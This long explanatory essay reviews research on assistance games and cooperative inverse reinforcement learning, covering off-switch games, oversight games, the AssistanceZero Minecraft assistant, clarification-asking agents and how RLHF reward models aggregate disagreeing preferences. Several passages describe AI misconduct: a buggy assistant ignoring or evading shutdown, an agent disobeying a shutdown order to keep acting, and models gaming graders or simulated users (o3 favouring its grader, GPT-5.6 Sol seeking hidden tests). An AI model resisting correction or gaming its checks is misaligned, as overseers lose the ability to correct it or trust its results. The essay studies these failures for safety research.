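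Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an assistant that assigns equal probability to three theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer tries to switch it off, which rules out blue. If guessing between the other two would achieve 50% of what is possible, and people left to themselves would achieve 60%, shutting down is better than guessing. But the assistant expects to achieve 100% by staying on, finding out which of the two is right and making it. In fact people want neither, a possibility that none of the assistant's theories includes.

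Russell replied, in an exchange printed in the essay, that this assistant is certain of something false. That can happen only if its prior gave the truth a probability of zero, so designers should start with a broad prior that gives the truth some probability. If the prior excludes the truth but includes something close enough to get people 99.9% of the available utility, they are still much better off than they would be on their own. He also questioned whether it is harmless for the machine to stay on and observe. If it is using scarce resources or standing on a railway line, it can't be sure that people would approve of its staying on, so the case for deferring applies to that choice too.

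Yudkowsky answered that the assistant doesn't need to be certain. It stops gathering evidence when more isn't worth gathering, and he expects every learning rule that anyone can currently write down to leave it far from human values at that point. With a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the machine off, but that wouldn't make the machine accept correction if a line of the rule turned out to be wrong.

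According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree about whether an assistant can end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence will correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners suggests that it can, even if its prior includes the truth, because some false accounts of a person fit everything she does, including her protests. The prior must therefore also give the truth enough weight relative to those false accounts, which is a harder condition to meet than Russell's.

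His figure of 99.9% also measures closeness by results, and designers can't easily check that in advance, as Cross and colleagues' railway example illustrates.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming mistake can remove an assistant's incentive to obey. A person's reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe action is always worth 1 to her, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ. In 10% of cases, the assistant's code has a plus sign where the minus should be.

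| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value in the faulty code | 2 | 54 |

The faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever she tells it, because its code values that action above the safe one for both values of θ. The code is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, and each of these costs her 50, which takes 2.5 off the average. She can never earn more than 2 in the other 95%, so the average is at most

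0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6

and she would do better not to use the assistant at all.

Adding an off switch does not help if the assistant decides for itself whether to obey. The assistant is uncertain about θ, as Russell's second principle requires, but not about the sign. Shutting down is worth 0, and under the faulty code, continuing is worth more than 0 for either value of θ. Because the assistant allows for a small chance that people give the wrong order, it treats the shutdown command as a mistake.

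Carey then gives the assistant a fixed rule to shut down whenever she tells it to. She can now order the safe action first and a shutdown afterwards. A sound assistant takes the safe action, which earns her 1, while a faulty one ignores the first order but obeys the second, which earns her 0. Her average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The rule works only in situations where she can give the command. If the faulty assistant can reach its goal without entering such a situation, its objective favours doing so, and the average is negative again. Carey also tried rewarding the assistant for shutting down. If the reward is large, a sound assistant shuts down too, and she gets nothing. If the reward exactly matches what the assistant would otherwise expect to receive, even the smallest gain from avoiding the command is enough to make the assistant avoid it.

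These examples are consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the assistant has correct beliefs about θ and the reward. Carey objects that people need an off switch precisely when such assumptions have failed. Obedience should therefore depend on as little as possible, ideally one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on an error-free prior and reward function.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It splits the objective into five parts in strict order of priority, with deference at the top and the task at the bottom. It proves that such an agent defers in a one-round game, and that over many rounds the probability of a safety violation stays below a bound even if the agent has learned each part slightly wrong. But an agent that puts deference first would defer even to the toddler in the car, unless designers also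 specify whose commands count.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

So far the person has known everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and keeps the rest, including a perfectly rational person and a shared payoff. In its example, someone wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

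| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. Saying yes is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average with version 1.0, so she refuses, and (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 with version 2.0, so she agrees. They get 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. She then knows that a question means modern code, and agrees only if she has version 2.0. The average is

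(3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4

This is the best possible pair of policies, yet under it the assistant bypasses a rational person half the time, even though the two have the same payoff. In one of the cases where it bypasses her, it makes a mistake she could have prevented.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the person already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell her all of it, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always defers. In the file game, the assistant only needs to say "legacy" or "modern" before asking. She then approves exactly the two good combinations, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Conversely, if the assistant knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to defer.

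Between these extremes, telling the person more can make the assistant defer less. A second version of the game has three equally likely systems and two types of code, A and B.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. The best the assistant can do is always ask. She refuses if the digit is 1 and agrees if it is 2, for an average of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, always asking is worth 7/6. Running code A at once and asking only about code B is worth more:

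(1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3

If the machine asks only about B, the human can infer from the question that the code is B. This helps her little when she can't tell version 1.0 from 1.1, because she then has to refuse B on both. Once she can tell them apart, she can block B on the version where it would be disastrous and approve it on the other. The extra information makes both her and the machine better off on average while giving her fewer decisions.

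Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one more possible message takes it from always asking to almost never asking. Some of these reversals also occur when the person infers nothing from being asked, so they do not depend on her decoding a signal. A company therefore can't assume that showing users more information will make its assistant consult them more.

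### More than one decision

A real assistant would make many decisions, and each question it asked would take up someone's time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The assistant proposes the bad action first, and the person tells it to shut down. The assistant learns that this action is bad, but the other might be good, and 99 rounds remain. It estimates that she will be better off if it sits out the round and proposes the other action next. This disobeys her shutdown command, though the assistant doesn't take the action she objected to. Giving her a third reply, "wait", solves the problem, because she can then save the shutdown command for when no action is worth taking.

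Asking a question also reduces the payoff. In the first worked case, deferring gains 6 over acting, so it is worthwhile if asking reduces the payoff by less than 6. At 99% certainty, deferring gains only 0.2. A household robot that asked permission before touching each mug would be safe but useless. The post suggests treating willingness to accept correction as a matter of degree.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) builds these costs into the game. At each step, an already trained agent either acts or asks, while the person either trusts it or oversees it. She can change the outcome only if the agent asks while she is overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, the person loses nothing whenever the agent gains by acting instead of asking. First, a single shared quantity must track what either player gains by changing policy. Second, the person must get no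 separate benefit from being asked. Designers can meet both conditions by giving the players the same reward, but then the theorem is nearly trivial.

Their shared reward subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action and a small penalty for each question and each act of oversight. In their gridworld, the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 for each of the other two. The payoffs below are for a step where the agent is about to drive into lava, and they leave out later steps.

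| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The two players clearly do best when the agent asks and the human oversees. But if the human always trusts the agent, asking only adds a penalty, and if the agent never asks, overseeing only adds a penalty. It is therefore also an equilibrium for the agent to act without asking and the human to trust it, and the agent then ends up in the lava. The theory guarantees that two players who each learn to improve their own results will settle into an equilibrium, but not that it will be the safe one.

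In the experiment, the two players did find the safe outcome. At first, the agent asked for oversight about half the time and the simulated person oversaw about half the time, which gave each a chance to discover that the other's help was useful. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate of intervention settled at 28%. The simulated person didn't know the agent's goal and, when overseeing, picked a random move that avoided the lava.

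Overman and Bayati also tested the method on 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as placing a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. Training reduced safety violations on these tasks too, but a language model played the human overseer. A real person might stop paying attention after enough harmless questions, which would give the agent less reason to ask. The shared reward also requires someone to specify which actions are unsafe, so part of the objective still has to be right from the start.

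## Whether assistance games can be solved and can help real people

An off-switch game has one decision and a few possible payoffs, but a household robot or a coding assistant makes thousands of decisions for someone who could want any of a vast number of things. Assistance games are of little practical use unless computers can find good policies for games of that size and those policies work with real people.

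In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argue that a system can help users more if a single policy both learns what they want and acts on it. RLHF and most inverse reinforcement learning work in two stages, first learning a reward and then acting on it. Their example is a robot that has to bake a pie while its owner is at work and can't answer questions. It doesn't know which filling she wants, but every pie needs a crust, so it makes the crust first and asks about the filling when she gets home. A two-stage system would have to settle on a reward before it started baking.

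With a single policy, the assistant also asks only the questions that matter. If some apples might have worms, the robot needs to know how she wants the wormy ones thrown away only if it finds any. Suppose there are 20 such contingencies, each with a 5% chance of arising. A system that has to learn the whole reward first asks 20 questions, while the assistant asks one on average. The assistant's computation is harder, though, because it has to plan around things it may learn later.

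### Removing the person's rules from the search

When designers reduce a CIRL game to a problem for a single planner, the planner has to choose a rule for the person at every step, with one action for each possible θ. Dhruv Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid this in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a person and a robot make either a sandwich or tomato soup from bread, meat and tomatoes. At each step, each player prepares one portion of an ingredient or does nothing, so each has four options. With two recipes, the planner faces 4² × 4 = 64 combinations of a rule for the person and an action for the robot at every step, and with ten recipes it faces more than four million.

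The shortcut relies on the person knowing everything that matters, including θ. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the meal, so at each step it already has the robot's response to anything she might do. Suppose the robot's plan is to prepare meat now, then bread if she prepared bread, or tomatoes if she prepared tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, starting with bread leads to the right meal and starting with tomatoes does not. If she wants soup, starting with tomatoes works, because the robot then adds the second portion of tomatoes while she adds the bread. The algorithm finds her best action for each recipe by checking her four options, so ten recipes take 40 checks instead of a comparison of about a million rules. It then chooses among only the robot's four actions, however many recipes there are.

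Malik and colleagues prove that this shortcut still finds the best policy. The same checks give the value of each of her options, so the algorithm can also plan for a person who makes mistakes, as long as she is more likely to choose better options. With the change, exact methods ran several orders of magnitude faster. But the planner still has to work through the robot's possible beliefs, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider that too slow for a robot that must respond while someone waits.

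### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Most earlier experiments had about ten possible reward functions or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each holds one of ten types of block, including air. θ is the finished house, which only the person can see, as a transparent blueprint. Both players gain a point whenever either places or breaks a block correctly, and both lose a point for each mistake.

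The goals are houses that people designed freely in Minecraft, so their walls and roofs are in sensible places, and an assistant can learn what houses tend to look like. The assistant needs to know very little about a particular house to help dig the foundation, but a lot to add the decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that tries actions and makes the ones followed by higher rewards more likely. PPO failed. Early in training, the assistant mostly guesses, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.4 points on average. The reward also includes points from the person's actions, which the assistant barely controls, and this noise makes good guesses hard to identify. The clearest pattern in the data is that placing blocks loses points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

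Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this changes the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

Their solution builds on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. In an assistance game both are uncertain, since the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network with four outputs:

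| Output | What it predicts or recommends |
|---|---|
| Policy | how promising each of the assistant's actions is |
| Value | the total reward from here to the end |
| Goal | for every position, the probability of each type of block in the finished house |
| Human action | the probability of each thing the person might do next |

To choose an action, the program simulates the game forward many times. At each simulated step, it picks an assistant action that has scored well or that it has rarely tried, and draws a human action from the fourth output. It scores the step by averaging over possible houses, weighted by the probabilities in the third output. If a position has an 80% chance of holding stone in the finished house, placing stone there scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the second output estimates the rest of the reward. The assistant then favours the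 action the search picked most often. Training adjusts the policy output to match the search's choices and the other three to match what happened in the game, including what the house turned out to be.

The table gives averages over 1,000 games with a simulated person, using houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of house built by the assistant |
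|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and used only the policy output. The search is therefore useful mainly for training, and the finished assistant takes little compute to run without it. The network does need memory, however. A version that saw only the current state of the building gave no help, because much of the evidence about θ is in what the person has done so far.

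### Choosing a simulated person

The assistant trained with a program that stood in for the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight candidates for that program. They recorded 18 games by five people, half played alone and half with an experienced player who could not see the blueprint. Some candidates learned to maximize reward, and others learned to imitate the recordings. The rest combined the two by searching for rewarding actions among those that were likely under the imitation model. The table shows the better-known reward-based candidate, which approximates the noisily rational model, and the best of the other two kinds.

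| Simulated person | Error in predicting real people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.2 | 99% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search | 2.0 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The noisily rational builder is far too fast and predicts people's actions very badly. Much of the work on inferring rewards relies on the same model, so this is a practical problem. The pure imitator predicts individual actions best, but its small errors build up until it falls well behind real people. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combination. Assistants trained with it, or with others of its kind, also worked best with simulated people they had not trained with, while assistants trained with simulated reward maximizers did worst.

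Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show that an assistant with the wrong idea of its user can be worse than none, even if it understands the task perfectly. Suppose a driver can take a slow road worth 0.5, or a fast one with a confusing junction where the right exit is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Left alone, she takes the slow road. A navigation assistant recommends the fast road and then the right exit, which is the best possible route. She follows each recommendation with probability α and otherwise does what she would have done anyway, which at the junction means guessing. Her average result is

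(1 − α)/2 + α²

If she follows 30% of the advice, she gets 0.44, which is less than the 0.5 she would get without it. The advice helps only if she follows it more than half the time. A better assistant would take her habits into account and recommend the slow road. In Dieckow and Murena's simulations, performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often its user would follow its advice.

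### Sixteen people in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two others they trained the way companies train coding tools and chatbots. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The other started from this model and then learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings, which corresponds to the first stage of RLHF.

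The assistance-game assistant reduced the number of blocks the chosen simulated person had to place or break from 245 to 179, and built 26% of the house. The imitation-trained assistant reduced that number by four and built 3% of the house.

They then ran a study with 16 people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, each participant built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with a human expert, in an order that varied. Nobody told the participants which assistant they had. They rated each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

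| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 |
| Assistance game | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the assistance-game assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one game it had built the walls one block too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. It follows from treating the person's action as evidence about the whole house, as an assistant in CIRL is supposed to do.

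The comparison favours the assistance game more than the ratings suggest. The imitation-trained assistant had only about nine recordings of an expert helper to copy, while the assistance-game assistant practised in simulation with an exact score for every block. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test full RLHF. They explain that raters would have to compare single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, so a rater would have to judge whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. They add that imitation alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. A version of RLHF that compared whole games would avoid the problem of judging single steps and might have been a stronger competitor.

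The study also gave every participant a blueprint, so each participant knew θ exactly. The results are therefore good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from someone's actions, but they don't cover people who are still deciding what kind of house they want.

### Guarantees for assistants that learn

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* provides such a guarantee for a simpler game, in which a person and an assistant play T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference θ, which may change between rounds. She acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward.

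When the assistant's behavior is fixed, the person knows how it will respond to each of her actions, so she is choosing from a menu of action–response pairs. Designing the assistant means deciding which response goes with each action. Adding a pair helps less when the menu already has good pairs for most of her preferences. Efficient algorithms for problems with this kind of diminishing returns can reach about 63% of the best possible reward, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in this game.

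The other difficulty is that she and the assistant learn separately, so it can't keep up if she keeps changing what her actions mean. To solve this, she changes her policy rarely, and the assistant uses a method that adapts quickly when she does. Their total shortfall from the 63% benchmark over T rounds then grows at most in proportion to about T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to about 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, which is slow for a daily task like making coffee. If the two agree in advance on a code that links sequences of her actions to assistant policies, halving it takes only four times as many rounds, and no algorithm can do much better.

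These results depend on three generous assumptions. The person has to follow a learning algorithm of her own. The assistant sees the reward after every round, which the original CIRL game rules out, although a user who rates each response would supply something similar. Finally, her preferences can change from round to round but can't depend on what the assistant has done. The paper proves fundamental limits on learning without this last condition, so the guarantee doesn't extend to an assistant that influences what its user wants.

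Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method for games that a single signal can resolve is much faster. The number of steps it needs is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has, and it reports when a single signal cannot resolve a game. Their block-building example, with two goals and two actions for each player, takes a handful of calculations.

But the method can demand a lot of the person. In that game, someone who wants the second shape signals it by putting her block on top. How much she gains from signaling depends on how error-prone she thinks the assistant is. If the assistant starts out thinking there is a 20% chance she wants the first shape, and is quite noisy (a β of 1), she gains 0.44 points out of a possible 2. With a β of 10, the assistant almost never makes mistakes, and she gains about 0.0025. A perfectly rational person would still notice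 the difference and signal, but a real one probably wouldn't. Designers can avoid this problem by having the method assume a noisy assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do this in most of their calculations, but they haven't tried it with people.

### Instructions that leave things out

The Minecraft assistant can't talk. For most people, the obvious way to tell an assistant what they want is to say it, and what they say usually depends on context. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that combines words with actions. (Tan Zhi-Xuan is also the first author of the critique of preference-based alignment, so at least one critic of single utility functions finds assistance games worth building on.)

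In one scenario, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" A good helper brings three of each. CLIPS reaches this answer by computing a joint plan for each goal she might have and estimating how likely she would be to act and speak as she did under that plan, with a language model supplying the probability of her words. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible.

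If the assistant hasn't moved yet and treats its own inaction as part of the joint plan, it will conclude that the person must want something she can get without help. CLIPS avoids this mistake by counting only the person's actions as evidence.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on 30 puzzles in which someone needs keys of the right colours to reach one of four gems. They asked 100 people to judge 15 puzzles each.

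| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of its chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% |
| Same method, words only | 0.55 | 90% |
| Same method, actions only | 0.31 | 43% |
| GPT-4V, a multimodal model from 2023 | 0.29 | 39% |
| Human judges | 0.67 | 83% |

No method could reach 1 in the first column, because in some puzzles the evidence fits more than one gem. The person in these tests was a program. CLIPS has to check every goal one at a time, which works for four gems but not for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. It also can't ask the person which key she means.

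### When to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation as an assistance game. θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language. Messages are actions, and each question, answer and correction carries a penalty. The paper's assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several possible intents and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the answers to a possible question and asks it only if asking has a higher expected value than acting.

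Suppose a user tells an assistant to send "the sales report" to a client, and there are two reports. The assistant thinks she means the first with 60% probability. Sending the right one is worth 10, sending the wrong one is worth 0, and a question costs her 1. Sending the first report at once is worth 6 on average, and asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask. Now suppose she only wants to see the report herself. If the assistant opens the wrong one she can say so, at a cost of 1.5. Opening the first report at once is worth

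10 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 9.4

which is better than asking. Earlier methods often asked whichever question reduced uncertainty most, even if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer.

On a test involving household tasks for users with particular tastes, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences without any training. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, but it still missed more than two in five preferences. Ordinary reasoning models asked too few questions, and the more reasoning effort they used, the fewer they asked.

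Other researchers train models to ask clarifying questions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) lets a model ask a question, answer directly or give several answers at once, and penalizes long answers and extra turns. A question therefore improves the model's score if it raises expected accuracy by more than the penalty for an extra turn. *SpeakRL* (2025) contributes 25,000 synthetic conversations that include ambiguous requests. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains one assistant with a patient simulated user, who answers a fixed number of questions, and another with an impatient one, who may stop at any time. The second assistant therefore has a reason to ask its most useful question first.

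Training against a simulated user brings back the problem of optimizing an imperfect proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for each piece of the user's hidden goal it uncovered. The simulated user was so cooperative that a vague question, such as whether there was anything else to add, prompted it to reveal the next piece. The model soon asked little else, a strategy that would have failed with a real user, who would have become annoyed. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training, which made the strategy ineffective.

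### Whether the idea has caught on

In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a 2026 review of the 2019 paper on assistive bandits, first author Lawrence Chan concluded that assistance games never gained much traction. By 2022 the field had settled on RLHF, in which no person acts alongside the machine and the machine has no explicit uncertainty about what the person wants. Chan thinks that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and that the theory had not been very fruitful. Chan says the bandit paper's central idea still holds, but that it isn't obvious how to build it into a working algorithm. Chan also thinks that even a toy application with real human data would have made the paper much stronger.

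Laidlaw and colleagues think the method can replace RLHF in training language models. In their plan, the person's and the assistant's messages are the actions, and θ comes from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model plays a person who wants one of these tasks done, and another judges at the end of the conversation whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because it is rewarded at the end of the conversation and not for a single pleasing answer. It would also gain less from fooling the user, since the judge checks its work against the real task. For a coding assistant, the judge could be a set of tests hidden from the user, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user would have missed.

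The judge is still a proxy, however. A model trained this way might learn to please the judge, as o3 came to favour its grader, or to look for the hidden tests, as METR found GPT-5.6 Sol doing. Training shapes how the assistant behaves in situations like those it practised on, but nothing ensures that it will stay unsure of its user's wishes, or defer to her, in very different ones. The theorems about deference don't guarantee this, because they assume that the assistant plays the game optimally.

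Chan is right about how companies came to train chatbots, but the difficulty of applying assistance games to complicated settings is no longer a strong objection. Assistants based on these games have outperformed more conventional ones in two such settings, Minecraft houses and household tasks described in plain language. The idea has also spread beyond alignment research to human–computer interaction, where *A decision theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* uses the same kind of two-player model to describe recommenders, adaptive software and intelligent assistants.

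Practical versions of assistance games leave out part of the original idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the person and the machine to adapt to each other, so that the person teaches and the machine learns from being taught. AssistanceZero and REVOIR both fix a model of the person in advance and train or plan around it. Real users will change how they behave once they get used to an assistant, and testing whether the assistant adapts would require following the same people for weeks.

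## Whether one objective can serve people who disagree

In the assistance games described so far, the assistant shares the reward of one person. A chatbot serves millions of people who want different things, so it can't share all their rewards. Suppose it must give everyone the same answer to a question, either A or B. Of every 100 users, 60 prefer A by one unit of utility and 40 prefer B by five units.

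| Way of deciding | For A | For B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count votes | 60 | 40 | A |
| Add up the gains in utility | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 5 = 200 | B |

Two theorems from the 1950s still frame the choice between these methods.

### Adding utilities and combining rankings

The economist John Harsanyi published the main argument for adding utilities in 1955. He assumed that each person's choices between risky prospects fit an expected-utility function, which excludes people with preferential gaps. He also assumed that the group's choices fit one, and that the group prefers whatever everyone prefers and is indifferent whenever everyone is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum, apart from an added constant:

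W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Because the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility W depends only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of her utilities for those outcomes, and it gives the group the average of its own. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities averages in this way for every possible lottery.

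The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten changes none of her choices, so "five units" is meaningful only if there is a way to compare utilities between people. If each of the 60 counted four times as much as each of the 40, A would win by 240 to 200. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to its assumption about the group. If two equally needy patients compete for one treatment, tossing a coin seems fairer than picking one, but the sum of utilities is the same either way.

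Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, starts with less information. Each person ranks three or more options and says nothing about how strongly she feels. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list the conditions Arrow set for combining such rankings:

- The rule works for any rankings people might submit.
- It produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
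- If everyone ranks A above B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of C.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all of these conditions. Voting rules in practice usually give up the last condition, and they can then give different results for the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters.

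| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Last choice | C | B | A | B | A |

The *Borda count* gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. An instant run-off eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. A rule called ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these results, so B wins.

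Arrow's theorem does not apply to Harsanyi's sum of utilities, because the sum uses strengths of preference, which rankings leave out. A company that wants to add up utilities therefore needs feedback that shows how strongly people prefer one option to another.

### What a pooled reward model does

RLHF usually pools all its raters' comparisons and fits one score per answer with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer answer A, 40 prefer answer B, and they always pick the answer they prefer. A then wins 60% of the comparisons, and its score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than B's. The Bradley–Terry model treats the 40% of comparisons that B wins as mistakes. Training on these scores then amplifies the majority's preference. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty for leaving the starting model has a strength of 0.1, A becomes 58 times as likely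 as B, so users get A 98% of the time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when each answer can have any score, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer picked at random. With only two answers, this is a majority vote. Suppose the company adds a third answer, C, which everyone considers slightly worse than B but otherwise similar. The 60 users rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A.

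| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The sum of utilities also favours B, but the agreement is accidental, because the Borda count does not measure how much the 40 care. If C had been a worse version of A, A's lead would have grown.

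Language models often generate many near-copies of one answer, so a reward model's ranking can depend on how many versions of each answer a company happened to collect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that gives less weight to answers with many similar ones in the data, though someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

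Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this kind of pooling with the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms students who need the money. The paper also proves that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from such comparisons, however many it has. Pooling does rank them correctly if disagreement is like random noise that affects every answer equally. Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be useful, because it limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences.

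They propose learning a range of scores for each answer, wide where raters disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response for 25% of prompts written to trick chatbots. A model that learned a range and judged each answer by the low end of that range did so for 13%, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

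A reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that models fitted in the standard ways sometimes rank B above A when every rater prefers A. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit every comparison, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. The fitted models can also miss a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even if some choice of weights would produce it. Ge and colleagues construct a voting rule that avoids both failures, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that makes them less common. The proofs of failure use worst-case constructions, so they don't establish how often real reward models contradict a unanimous preference.

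### How much average utility is lost

Raters' mistakes can reveal how strongly they feel. Suppose the 100 users are noisily rational, with a β of 1. The 60 who slightly prefer A pick it 73% of the time, while the 40 who strongly prefer B pick B more than 99% of the time. A then wins only 44% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly favours B. If β rises above about 1.6, the 60 pick A consistently enough that it wins most comparisons again.

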